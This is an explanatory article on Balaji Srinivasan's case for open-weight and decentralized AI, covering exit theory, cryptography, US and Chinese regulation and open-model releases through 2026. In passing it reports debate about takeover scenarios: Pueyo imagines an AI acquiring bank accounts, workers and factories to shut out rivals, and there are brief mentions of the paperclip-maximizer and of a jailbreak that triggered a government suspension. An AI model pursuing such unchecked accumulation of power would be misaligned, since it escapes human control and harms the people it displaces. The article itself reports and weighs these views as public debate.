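# Balaji Srinivasan's case for open-source and decentralized AI

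## Who is Balaji Srinivasan, and what does he mean by decentralized AI?

Balaji Srinivasan is an American entrepreneur and investor who wants people to be able to download, run and keep AI models, so that no government or company can take them away. He worked in genetics, venture capital and cryptocurrency before turning to AI. His book *The Network State* (2022) proposes that online communities could grow into countries. He uses "decentralized AI" to mean AI that many groups build and run, outside the control of any one state or company.

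Srinivasan set out the idea at greatest length on 11 December 2023, in a conversation with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He published a much shorter version in summer 2025 as the essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The two are mostly consistent, but "decentralized" means something different in each.

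### Career and interests

Srinivasan holds a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford, and an online course he taught there in 2013 reached more than 250,000 students, according to the biography published with a tim.blog interview (2021). He co-founded Counsyl, which sold genetic tests to couples planning to have children and which the diagnostics company Myriad later bought. His company Teleport helped people move between countries, and another, Earn.com, let people earn cryptocurrency by answering email. The crypto exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com in 2018 and made him its chief technology officer in the weeks between the recording and release of Conversations with Tyler's *Balaji Srinivasan on the Power and Promise of the Blockchain* (2018). He has also been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in crypto and AI, and he co-founded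 Coin Center, which advocates for cryptocurrency in Washington.

So his financial interests align with his argument. He thinks cryptography will keep AI in check because some things require a private key, a secret number that lets its holder unlock data, sign messages or control a device or account. An AI that can fake a photograph still cannot fake a signature without the key. His 2024 SuperAI talk, *Decentralized AI*, is about this relationship between AI and cryptography. He also told Labenz that with Bitcoin at a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their wealth to crypto, and that these were the people who would not submit to Washington or Beijing. He expects holders of crypto, which he has spent years building and promoting, to pay for the AI he wants.

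That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at the steps in his argument that depend on cryptocurrency, at least one of which has changed. In 2023 he said that AI cannot break cryptography, but that some of it would fail if anyone proved that P equals NP, which means roughly that every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. In the 2025 essay he drops this condition and says AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations, though nobody has proved that.

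The historian Slobodian (2024) calls Srinivasan a multimillionaire and an anti-government crusader. His harsher complaint is that many in Srinivasan's Silicon Valley circle who once talked of leaving the United States have since sought to sell to its government, and that their principles faded once the state became a big customer.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model works by doing a long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The developer sets the weights through training. This involves running the calculation over an enormous body of text, measuring how far each prediction missed, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. Anyone who has that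 file, suitable hardware and the right software can run the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers, and users use the model through an app or a paid interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and enough information about its training for others to study and rebuild it.

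| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | The answers, and whatever the developer chooses to publish | The weights and the model's structure, usually without the training data | The weights, the code and how the training went |
| **Change** | The instructions, plus any customization the developer sells | The weights themselves, through further training | The weights, and the training process that produced them |
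| **Keep** | Nothing; the developer can alter or withdraw the service | A permanent copy | A permanent copy and the recipe |

Being able to inspect a model's weights is a long way from understanding them, because they are just billions of numbers. Publishing the weights also does not always mean giving up legal rights over them. Some open-weight licenses limit what users may do, though a license is much easier to ignore than a server that blocks access.

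Srinivasan, like many people, uses "open source" for both open-source and open-weight models, which can all be downloaded. Most of the releases that matter to his argument, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, are open-weight. The distinction makes little difference for his purposes because he cares about the bottom row of the table. A user who has the file can keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt, changes its policy or receives a court order.

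Keeping a model is useful only to someone who can run it. Local inference means running a trained model on one's own machine instead of a company's servers, and whether this is practical depends mostly on memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, with some loss of accuracy. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes even after the same rounding, so running it requires a rack of expensive equipment that a company, a university or a determined club might own.

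The attraction of local inference is privacy and ownership. Wang, an advocate quoted by the crypto news outlet Blockworks in *AI needs to be decentralized*, points out that the user's data never has to leave the device and that the user "owns the model". Wang also concedes that OpenAI trains on far more powerful hardware than consumers have, and suggests that decentralized projects might train smaller models or adapt large ones. The hardware gap limits how independent local inference can make anyone, because someone with a data center has to make a large model first and then decide to give it away.

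### Exit and the network state

Srinivasan's argument for why owning a copy matters so much predates his interest in language models by a decade and comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that people unhappy with a group can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and argue for change, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. Exit can also improve the group left behind, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, because departures signal that something is wrong.

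Hirschman wanted partly to persuade economists to pay more attention to voice. Srinivasan used the same two ideas to argue for exit. In October 2013 he spoke at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, and a transcript is available as *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit Lyrics*. He told the audience that Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft as employees number 26,000 and 26,001, so they started Google, and Microsoft ended up imitating them. Srinivasan's father, who grew up on a dirt floor in India, could not have fixed the economy by voting within his lifetime, and emigrated. The talk's political conclusion was that Silicon Valley should "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He added that nobody should fight over it, because the government has aircraft carriers.

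He also said that day that in open-source software, voice is a patch and exit is a fork, an example that fits AI better than he could have known. A patch is a proposed correction, which the people in charge of the project can accept or refuse. A fork is a copy of the whole project that someone develops separately, without needing permission. Forking requires having something to copy, so a customer who dislikes how a closed model has changed can complain or switch to a rival, but cannot copy last year's version.

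*The Network State* proposes a form of government based on members' freedom to leave. In the chapter *On Network States*, Srinivasan describes a community that forms online around a moral conviction, learns to act together, jointly buys property in scattered places around the world, and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from an existing government. A founder leads it and, with a group of engineers, holds administrator's control over everything digital inside it, including, as Srinivasan imagines it, money, doors and drones. That is a startling amount of power, and he offers two protections against its abuse. Members hold their own private keys, so the state cannot easily seize their assets, and they can leave whenever they like. He calls Bitcoin, as money no government controls, the ultimate guarantor of exit.

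The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on democratic control of technology, replies to this in *We need network societies, not network states*. It accepts exit as a necessary right but objects that exit "requires something to exit to". People who are free to move from one founder-king to another gain less than the theory implies.

Srinivasan has been running a small version of the experiment himself. In 2024 he opened the Network School, a residential community for technology workers, in a hotel in Forest City, a mostly empty Chinese-built development in southern Malaysia. It began with 128 people, by his count, and grew to several hundred at a time, paying from about $1,500 a month, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026). People then claimed online that Israelis were living there on second passports, although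 Malaysia generally bars Israeli passport holders. Investigators found no misuse of travel documents, but on 21 July 2026 the local council revoked the school's business license, citing breaches of the license and of the rules for using the premises. The next day Srinivasan was in Central Asia, signing a memorandum with Kazakhstan's authorities (Ang, 2026, *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*). The school's branch there had opened by early September, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026), and the country's president received him in November (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*).

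CTech reads the closure as proof that would-be digital states still depend on whoever governs the land they occupy. That is true, but Srinivasan left, and another government wanted him. Similarly, a person with a downloaded model can leave an AI provider, but their computer is still in some government's jurisdiction.

### Polytheistic AI and amplified intelligence

In the book, Srinivasan acknowledges a gap in his theory of exit. It is much easier to leave a company like Ford than one like Google, which most people outside China can hardly avoid. He grants that people might want a say in how such a company runs, but then sets the problem aside. An AI far ahead of all others would pose the same problem on a larger scale, because everyone would need to use it. Exit can work in AI only if people have several strong models to choose from.

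Srinivasan says there are many strong AI models of similar ability rather than one dominant model, and he calls this polytheistic AI. The religious language began as a jab at writers on AI risk, who often worry that a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips would turn everything on Earth into paperclips, including people. To Srinivasan, this sounds like the God of the Old Testament turning people into pillars of salt. He told Labenz that such thinking was "Abrahamic", and that someone raised among many gods would more readily imagine many AIs, each with its own followers, in a "war of the gods". His evidence in 2023 was mostly cultural and political. He argued that China would insist on an AI it controlled, the United States would have its own, and India would probably add more.

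By 2025 Srinivasan was presenting his forecast as an observation. He wrote in the essay that models "from many factions" had converged on similar capabilities, with no huge lead for the best one, and that people should therefore expect a balance of power. This claim is stronger than the one he made to Labenz, and better, because anyone can check whether it still holds by measuring the gap between the best model and the rest.

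He describes the powers in this balance as fusions of humans and AI, rather than AIs acting alone. He prefers to read "AI" as "amplified intelligence," a tool that multiplies what a person can do and has no independent existence. He argues that people have been merging with their tools for hundreds of thousands of years, starting with fire, because cooking moved part of digestion outside the body and freed energy for a bigger brain. He sees the language model as the next such tool. Where others worry about an artificial Elon Musk, he expects AI to make twenty more people as effective as Musk. "The smarter you are, the smarter the AI is," he wrote in the essay, since someone still has to write the prompt and check the result.

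Labenz was not persuaded. He cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical diagnoses in which the AI alone did better than doctors using it, and noted that a model put in a loop with a goal already starts to act on its own. Srinivasan replied that some people would lose their jobs, but that this was a long way from the end of the world. He draws the line at AI that can survive without human cooperation, which would require robots able to mine ore, build data centers and defend them. But he ended a list of his thoughts, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* in June 2025, by admitting that everything could change if AI that prompts, checks and copies itself in the physical world "really gets going".

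In the same post, Srinivasan changes what he means by decentralized AI. "Decentralized AI is already here," he wrote, "and it's essentially polytheistic AI." In 2023 he had used the term more narrowly. He divided the world into American technology under American regulation, Chinese technology under Chinese regulation, and a free global remainder, and he placed decentralized AI in the remainder. OpenAI and DeepMind were "Blue AI", the property of Democratic America. Under the 2025 definition, those same companies count toward decentralization just by competing with each other. Five equally strong closed models, all run from California, would count as polytheistic even though users couldn't keep a copy of any of them. The essay gives three reasons for thinking AI has a decentralizing effect, of which only the last requires anyone to publish weights: the number of AI companies, the amount a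 small team can now do, and the supply of good open-source models.

His thesis needs both meanings of decentralized AI. In his view, having many strong models prevents any single one from ruling, and downloadable weights let people leave the companies and governments that run the other models. Cryptography protects what they take with them. Because each AI still needs a human to direct it, spreading the models also spreads power among people. He therefore counts the freedom to compute alongside the freedoms to speak and to transact. When Labenz remarked that the spread of these models would be very hard to contain, Srinivasan answered that this was good.

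## Why does he think open models protect freedom?

Srinivasan welcomes the spread of AI models because he expects governments to use fear of AI to take control of computing, and he thinks they will fail to control people who already have copies of the models. He argued this in December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

He described to Labenz three freedoms and the technology that protects each. Social media that nobody can censor protects the freedom to speak, cryptocurrency protects the freedom to transact, and open-source AI, with no legal limit on computing power, protects the freedom to compute. Someone who reads, writes and programs through an AI model needs the freedom to compute in order to use the other two. Srinivasan places these technologies in the tradition of BitTorrent, the Pirate Bay and encrypted messaging, which are hard to stop because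 there is no single company for a government to pressure.

### AI control and the 2023 executive order

On The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan said of the US government, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." As evidence, he accused it of helping to cause the COVID-19 pandemic and of risking nuclear war with Russia, and said that nobody had lost their job over either. He called people who trusted Washington to make AI safe "useful idiots".

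Biden's order told developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and to share the results of their safety tests. No model then on the market was thought to have needed that many operations. Srinivasan wrongly called the threshold a "compute ban". It required reporting but didn't stop anyone from training a model. He made a better point when he compared it to the income tax, whose first form was simple and concerned only the very rich. He expected the threshold to grow into a "software FDA", a reference to the agency that must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

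He based his prediction on nuclear energy. In the 1970s, regulators required American nuclear plants to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. In his telling, whenever nuclear power became cheaper than its rivals, this rule let regulators demand more safety until the advantage was gone. The country ended up with nuclear weapons but much less nuclear electricity than it could have had.

This is partly right. Regulation did make American reactors more expensive, but utilities also stopped ordering them because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing costs rose. France regulated its reactors too, and gets most of its electricity from them. Srinivasan also leaves out the controls on nuclear weapons, which have helped limit them to nine countries and which few people wish had been looser.

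President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had published an export rule covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026). So within 15 months, a threshold first used to require reports was also used for export controls, much as Srinivasan had feared. But the export rule did not cover open-weight models, and the new administration declined to enforce it.

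### Three spheres and the need for sovereignty

Srinivasan also doubted that Washington could enforce its rules abroad. He said a policy needs people with guns to enforce it, and other countries have their own. If American regulators stifled AI at home, development would continue in the other two of his three spheres, China and the free remainder of the world.

He thought China had an advantage because it could order its population to produce and clean training data, and could put robots on its streets without years of planning disputes. The global sphere's advantage, he thought, was that it could ignore copyright. India built a large drug industry by disregarding Western patents, and he wanted it to do the same with "generic AI" by training models on every film, song and book and leaving the owners to sue in Indian courts. He argued that Spotify survived where Napster didn't partly because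 Spotify was in Europe, far enough from the American record companies that they had to negotiate.

Srinivasan adapted his conclusion from the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that people who are serious about software should make their own hardware. "If you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty," Srinivasan said, because a developer with excellent chips can't use them where the law forbids it.

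The legal point is sound, but the forecast hasn't gone well. He suggested that San Francisco might become the Xerox PARC of AI, after the laboratory that invented much of the personal computing technology other companies profited from. In 2026 he still described open models as a few months behind the best closed ones, which were American. The leading open models came mostly from China, so his free sphere depends on models given away by one of the powers it is supposed to be independent of. In 2023 he had described China as the most centralized of the three spheres and the one with the least privacy.

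### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence for Srinivasan's distrust of Washington came from a Republican administration, although he had mostly blamed Democrats. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos was limited to selected organizations. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

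Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

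The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

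On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organizations have Mythos back. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a letter, the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Government testing before release is much closer to a software FDA than anything in Biden's order, even though it rests on one company's promise rather than a law.

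Anyone with a downloaded model could have kept working through all 19 days. Developers who had built products on Fable told The Information that they felt burned, and that open models appealed to them because the government would struggle to stop companies using them. According to Fortune (2026), customers learned from the order not to rely on American closed models for anything essential, and more American businesses began talking about open ones.

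The episode is weaker evidence that officials only pretend to care about safety. They gave a security reason, Mayer Brown accepts that the public record offers some factual basis for it, and they backed down in under three weeks. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and open process set out in law. The order did not come from such a process, which is reason enough to want a spare copy of a model, whatever the officials' motives. Srinivasan does not seem to have commented publicly on the suspension.

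### "Personal, private, programmable"

He had presented his own alternative a day or two before the order, at the SuperAI conference in Singapore, which ran on 10 and 11 June (SuperAI, 2026). He calls this way of computing "personal, private, programmable". He had first posted the idea on X on 28 January, predicting that open-weight models would probably match Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, within months (quoted in erdscribe's *Personal Private Programmable*).

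The scheme puts a person's files, an open-weight model and a private key on one laptop. The files are in formats that any program can read, such as plain text for notes or the standard format for saved email. The model reads them all at once and can find connections between them, for example between a note from last week and a message from three years ago. Nothing goes to a company's servers. Many people already use Claude to read their notes, but this sends the notes to Anthropic. Srinivasan (2026), in *Personal, Private, Programmable*, wants a local model to do this instead.

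Private keys let people share documents securely. Each has a matching public key, which its owner can give to anyone. When someone sends a colleague a document, their laptop encrypts it with the colleague's public key, and only the colleague's private key can decrypt it. The file can therefore pass through the group's own server or a public blockchain without the server's operator or anyone else along the way being able to read it. Srinivasan admitted in January that connecting computers directly, without a server, is hard.

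Cryptographers wanted something like this for decades, but ordinary people are bad at looking after keys. Srinivasan says it's easy to keep a key safe by burying it in the desert, or handy by posting it on a website, but hard to do both. He thinks cryptocurrency solved this by giving people a reason to be careful, since anyone who loses the key loses the money. He counts hundreds of millions of crypto wallets, but that probably overstates how many people are ready for his scheme, because customers of a crypto exchange often leave their keys with the exchange and so still depend on a company.

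He also argues that people may have no choice but to store their data locally. He says models as good at hacking as Mythos will eventually be open-weight, and then anything in the cloud that AI can hack probably will be hacked, because an attacker has to succeed only once. But the same models can attack a laptop, and most people are worse at security than Google is. Local storage does give thieves less to gain from each break-in, because a laptop contains one person's files and a cloud provider's systems may contain millions of people's.

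### Who can run the models?

How much freedom the scheme gives depends on which model fits on the laptop. At half a byte per weight, the memory needed is:

- 35 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 17.5 gigabytes
- 2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The first fits on a good laptop and leaves some memory for the conversation and other programs. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025; current text cites material from April 2026) reports that one model of that size, Qwen3.6 from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores about as well on a broad index of tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong closed model from September 2025. That is probably enough for a lot of everyday work.

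The second needs 80 times as much memory. Its weights alone would fill 18 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone who can't afford to buy those chips has to rent them, and the owner of a rented machine can switch it off or receive a court order.

So some people have better exit options than others. An individual can switch to a model that resembles last year's closed ones, while a large company can switch to one within months of the frontier. Nobody can switch to their own copy of Fable, because Anthropic has never published its weights. Running a local model also still takes some expertise. Raffel, who supports local models, concedes that choosing one, compressing it and finding software to run it is confusing even with tools made for beginners.

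Access to future open models is less secure than access to current ones. A downloaded model lasts, but it doesn't improve much by itself, and training a much better one costs more than any group of volunteers can pay. Raffel points out that the best open models come from rich companies, disproportionately Chinese ones, and worries that these companies will become less generous as costs rise. His answer is public funding, but that would mean relying on governments, which Srinivasan would probably dislike. Governments can also restrict hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but it can make new ones harder to build.

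### What can private keys guarantee?

Srinivasan's scheme also works only if the cryptography is secure. He uses the word "provably" for this in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, which is too strong because cryptographic proofs are usually conditional. They show that anyone who could break a system could also solve some mathematical problem, which cryptographers assume is hard.

Bitcoin is a good example. Its private key is a very large number, *k*. The public key is a point *Q* on a curve, which the wallet finds by adding a fixed starting point *G* to itself *k* times:

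*Q* = *kG*

A computer can use a shortcut to get from *k* to *Q* in a few hundred steps. Getting back from *Q* to *k* takes around 2^128 steps by the best known methods for ordinary computers, which is far too many to carry out. But nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a faster method for quantum computers, though it needs a much bigger machine than anyone is known to have built.

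Srinivasan's 2023 caveat about P and NP was more careful but still too weak. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that Bitcoin's keys are safe. It would show only that some problems in NP are hard, and recovering *k* might not be one of them.

Shor's discovery is why governments and companies are moving to new systems, many of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the systems' security depends on how hard it is to find certain points in it. The US standards agency NIST issued two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as final standards in August 2024.

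The new systems also rest on an assumption, because nobody has proved that finding those points is hard for a quantum computer, or even for an ordinary one. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method.

Srinivasan is right that AI can't simply guess a private key, but he was wrong to say "provably". Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, so a person or an AI could still find one, as Shor did.

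In February 2026, Srinivasan argued that private keys may determine who controls advanced AI and robots, as Bitcoin.com reported in *Not Your Keys, Not Your Bots* (2026). Keys can stop a stranger from giving orders to someone else's drone, but they help much less against an AI that already has permission to use them. For example, an AI agent that pays its owner's bills needs access to the owner's key, and if it uses that key for something the owner never wanted, the signature will still be valid.

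## How has he responded to open model releases, from Llama and Mistral to DeepSeek and Kimi?

In 2023 Srinivasan talked mainly about the risk that regulators would take open models away. By 2025 the best open models came from China, and he was trying to explain why Chinese companies would release them for free.

### Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. That December, Srinivasan told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that proliferation is good because nobody has an advantage if everybody has a copy. Labenz answered that even most people in AI safety would say Llama 2 had been good for safety, and Srinivasan replied that they had opposed it.

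Labenz replied that opinion had been divided. The main worry, he said, was that much stronger models might be close, and that nobody could predict what would happen if those spread. Llama 2 was much weaker than that. Meanwhile, it had helped researchers by providing the weights they needed to study what goes on inside a model and to develop representation engineering, which finds the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty and adjusts it to change the model's behavior.

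Srinivasan didn't address the point about stronger models. He said that if Llama 2 spread, some businesses would suffer and some doctors would earn less, but that this was still the "normal world". He then went back to asking how an AI without robots could kill anyone. But Labenz's distinction matters, because a harmless release is evidence against people who said that release would do harm, but hardly any evidence against people who expected harm to start several models later.

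Mistral, a French startup, released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link identifies a file so that a program can find other people's computers that have copies. Because there is no central server to shut down, the file stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it. The AI safety researcher Paul Röttger put 178 questions to the model, and it readily gave answers about the benefits of ethnic cleansing and ways to kill one's wife, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. Röttger mainly complained that Mistral had published no safety tests and hadn't warned anyone that the model was unmoderated. The company then added a warning to its website, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

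Srinivasan and Labenz didn't discuss Mistral, though Mistral's release used the same file-sharing technology that Srinivasan held up as a model for open AI. He likes that no government can delete a file shared this way, while his critics worry that its maker can't fix it.

In November 2023, between the Mistral release and the podcast, Srinivasan posted about much more powerful AIs. A reader's comment on Tomas Pueyo's newsletter Uncharted Territories paraphrases him as saying that the best way to make such AIs do what people want is to have several open-source ones that compete and cooperate with each other. In another post that month, he argued that China guaranteed there would be at least two such AIs, and that the physical world would slow the first one down enough for rivals to appear.

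Pueyo disagreed about the slowdown. He replied that an AI could open bank accounts, hire people and order parts from factories without leaving the internet, and that within months it might control enough of the digital world to stop any competitor. So they differ about whether the second AI would arrive before the first had done something irreversible. Srinivasan's balance of power would work only if other models quickly caught up with the best one.

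### DeepSeek and "AI overproduction"

Srinivasan's 2023 account of China gave no obvious reason to expect free models from Chinese companies. He told Labenz that China copied American technologies to have "root" (an administrator's full control) over its own versions, and that Xi Jinping in a sense held the private keys. A company that publishes a model's weights gives that control to everyone who downloads them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and it came close to the best American models of the time.

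In March 2025 Srinivasan explained China's open releases as "AI overproduction". He returned to the idea in a later post announcing an "AI flippening", after Chinese open models had passed American ones in total downloads. According to Aigazine, he argues that China floods the market with free models for everything from computer vision to robotics, which makes AI software a commodity and destroys Western companies' profit margins. China then makes its money on hardware such as self-driving cars and smart devices, which it is already better at manufacturing. He sees China repeating what it did in other industries, where it studied products, copied and improved them, made them in huge quantities and undercut everyone on price.

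Suppose a robot costs $6,000 and the buyer pays an American company another $4,000 for the software that runs it. If a free model works as well, the buyer saves $4,000. The robot's manufacturer can then raise its price to capture some of the savings, or keep its price the same and sell many more robots. A country that makes robots therefore gains from free software, even if its own software companies earn nothing.

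His prediction about volume was right. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads by mid-2025, according to the Atom Project data he cited. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed three billion downloads by August 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times. But in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds, were also all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Developers on OpenRouter can switch easily and probably care more about price than most customers do, so the ranking likely overstates China's share of the whole market.

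So far, the profits haven't moved as he expected. Free models have put pressure on American prices, and Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Yet Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter in July 2026, according to Tunguz's *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (2026). A lot of the hardware money also goes to an American company, Nvidia. Running the most capable version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). Srinivasan was thinking of cars and devices, though, where free models may take longer to have an effect.

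He also probably gave Beijing too much credit for planning it. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese companies first published their weights to gain users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had spoken publicly about open-source AI before July 2026, when Xi committed the country to it in a speech in Shanghai. The companies seem to have found a strategy that suited them, and the state adopted it later.

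### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, in the same week as Xi's speech. It has 2.8 trillion weights, divided into groups called experts, and uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. This saves a lot of calculation, although the machine still has to hold all 896 in memory. Moonshot estimates that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

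Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under a stricter license than K2's. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared the two. The K2 license required very large commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 license requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and doesn't claim it is open source.

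A university running K3 for its own staff can ignore that clause. But most people will have to rent K3 from a hosting company, and large hosting companies need permission from Moonshot, which is Chinese. People who can't run their own copy therefore depend more on Moonshot's terms than those who can.

In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut them off from American customers without a license (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). The day after K3's announcement, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, guessed that the administration would take a subtler approach. He predicted that it would have every agency hint at risks in Chinese models, such as hidden backdoors, until regulated companies avoided them. "It needn't be that well justified," he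 wrote, in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. This is a good example of what Srinivasan means by AI control. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

On 24 July more than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and give people defending against hackers tools as good as the hackers' own. They conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Meta, Mistral, Google and even OpenAI signed, but Anthropic didn't.

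Coinbase and Andreessen Horowitz, where Srinivasan used to work, also signed the letter. He does not seem to have commented publicly on K3, its license or the letter, and we can't infer his views from his former employers' signatures.

### Is AI decentralizing?

In his 2025 essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan called AI "empirically decentralizing". That claim is easier to defend because open models aren't falling further behind. Tunguz, an investor, compared the best open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Open models repeatedly caught up between 2023 and 2026, first with DeepSeek R1 and most recently with K3, but they never clearly led, and a new closed model pulled ahead each time.

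Before K3, people put the gap between open and closed models at six to nine months, and Lambert thought K3 had cut it to three to five months. By December 2026 it was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used Artificial Analysis scores. The best open model by then was K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison noted at its launch that it was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Moonshot's own tests.

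Three months is a short lead in most industries, and it supports Srinivasan's claim that nobody is far ahead. Moonshot also came this close with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits his argument that AI lets smaller teams do more. But the estimate compares open models with publicly available closed ones, and companies can withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A three-month lead also matters more when models are improving quickly. If Pueyo is right that a few months could be enough for one AI to shut out its rivals, the present gap isn't obviously short enough to prevent that.

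The essay's "many factions" are harder to find in Lambert's July ranking of the leading developers, which had five American companies, three Chinese ones, and none from India or the free global sphere that Srinivasan hoped for in 2023. Only two of the eight models had open weights, K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, and both were Chinese. Meta, whose Llama models did much to get open AI started, was sixth with Muse Spark 1.1, which Lambert did not list as open. Mistral, which wasn't ranked, still publishes models, but since 2024 it has also sold some only as a service. Both companies signed the July letter, so they still support other developers' right to publish weights.

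### What if Beijing changes its mind?

The Chinese companies that Srinivasan's free sphere depends on have to obey their government. On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

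Officials who can grant a license can also refuse it for the next model, even if, as a defender of Srinivasan could say, the draft makes licenses easy to get and comes too late to take back K3.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models tomorrow, the damage would be limited. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, so users of open models would lose roughly three months at first. They might lose more later, because Chinese and American developers borrow from each other. Lambert points out that one of K3's main design ideas is closely related to methods in American open models, and that the ideas behind it came largely from academic research. Srinivasan's argument would still hold, but it would rest on weaker models and depend more on companies like Amazon.

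### Who pays for the next model?

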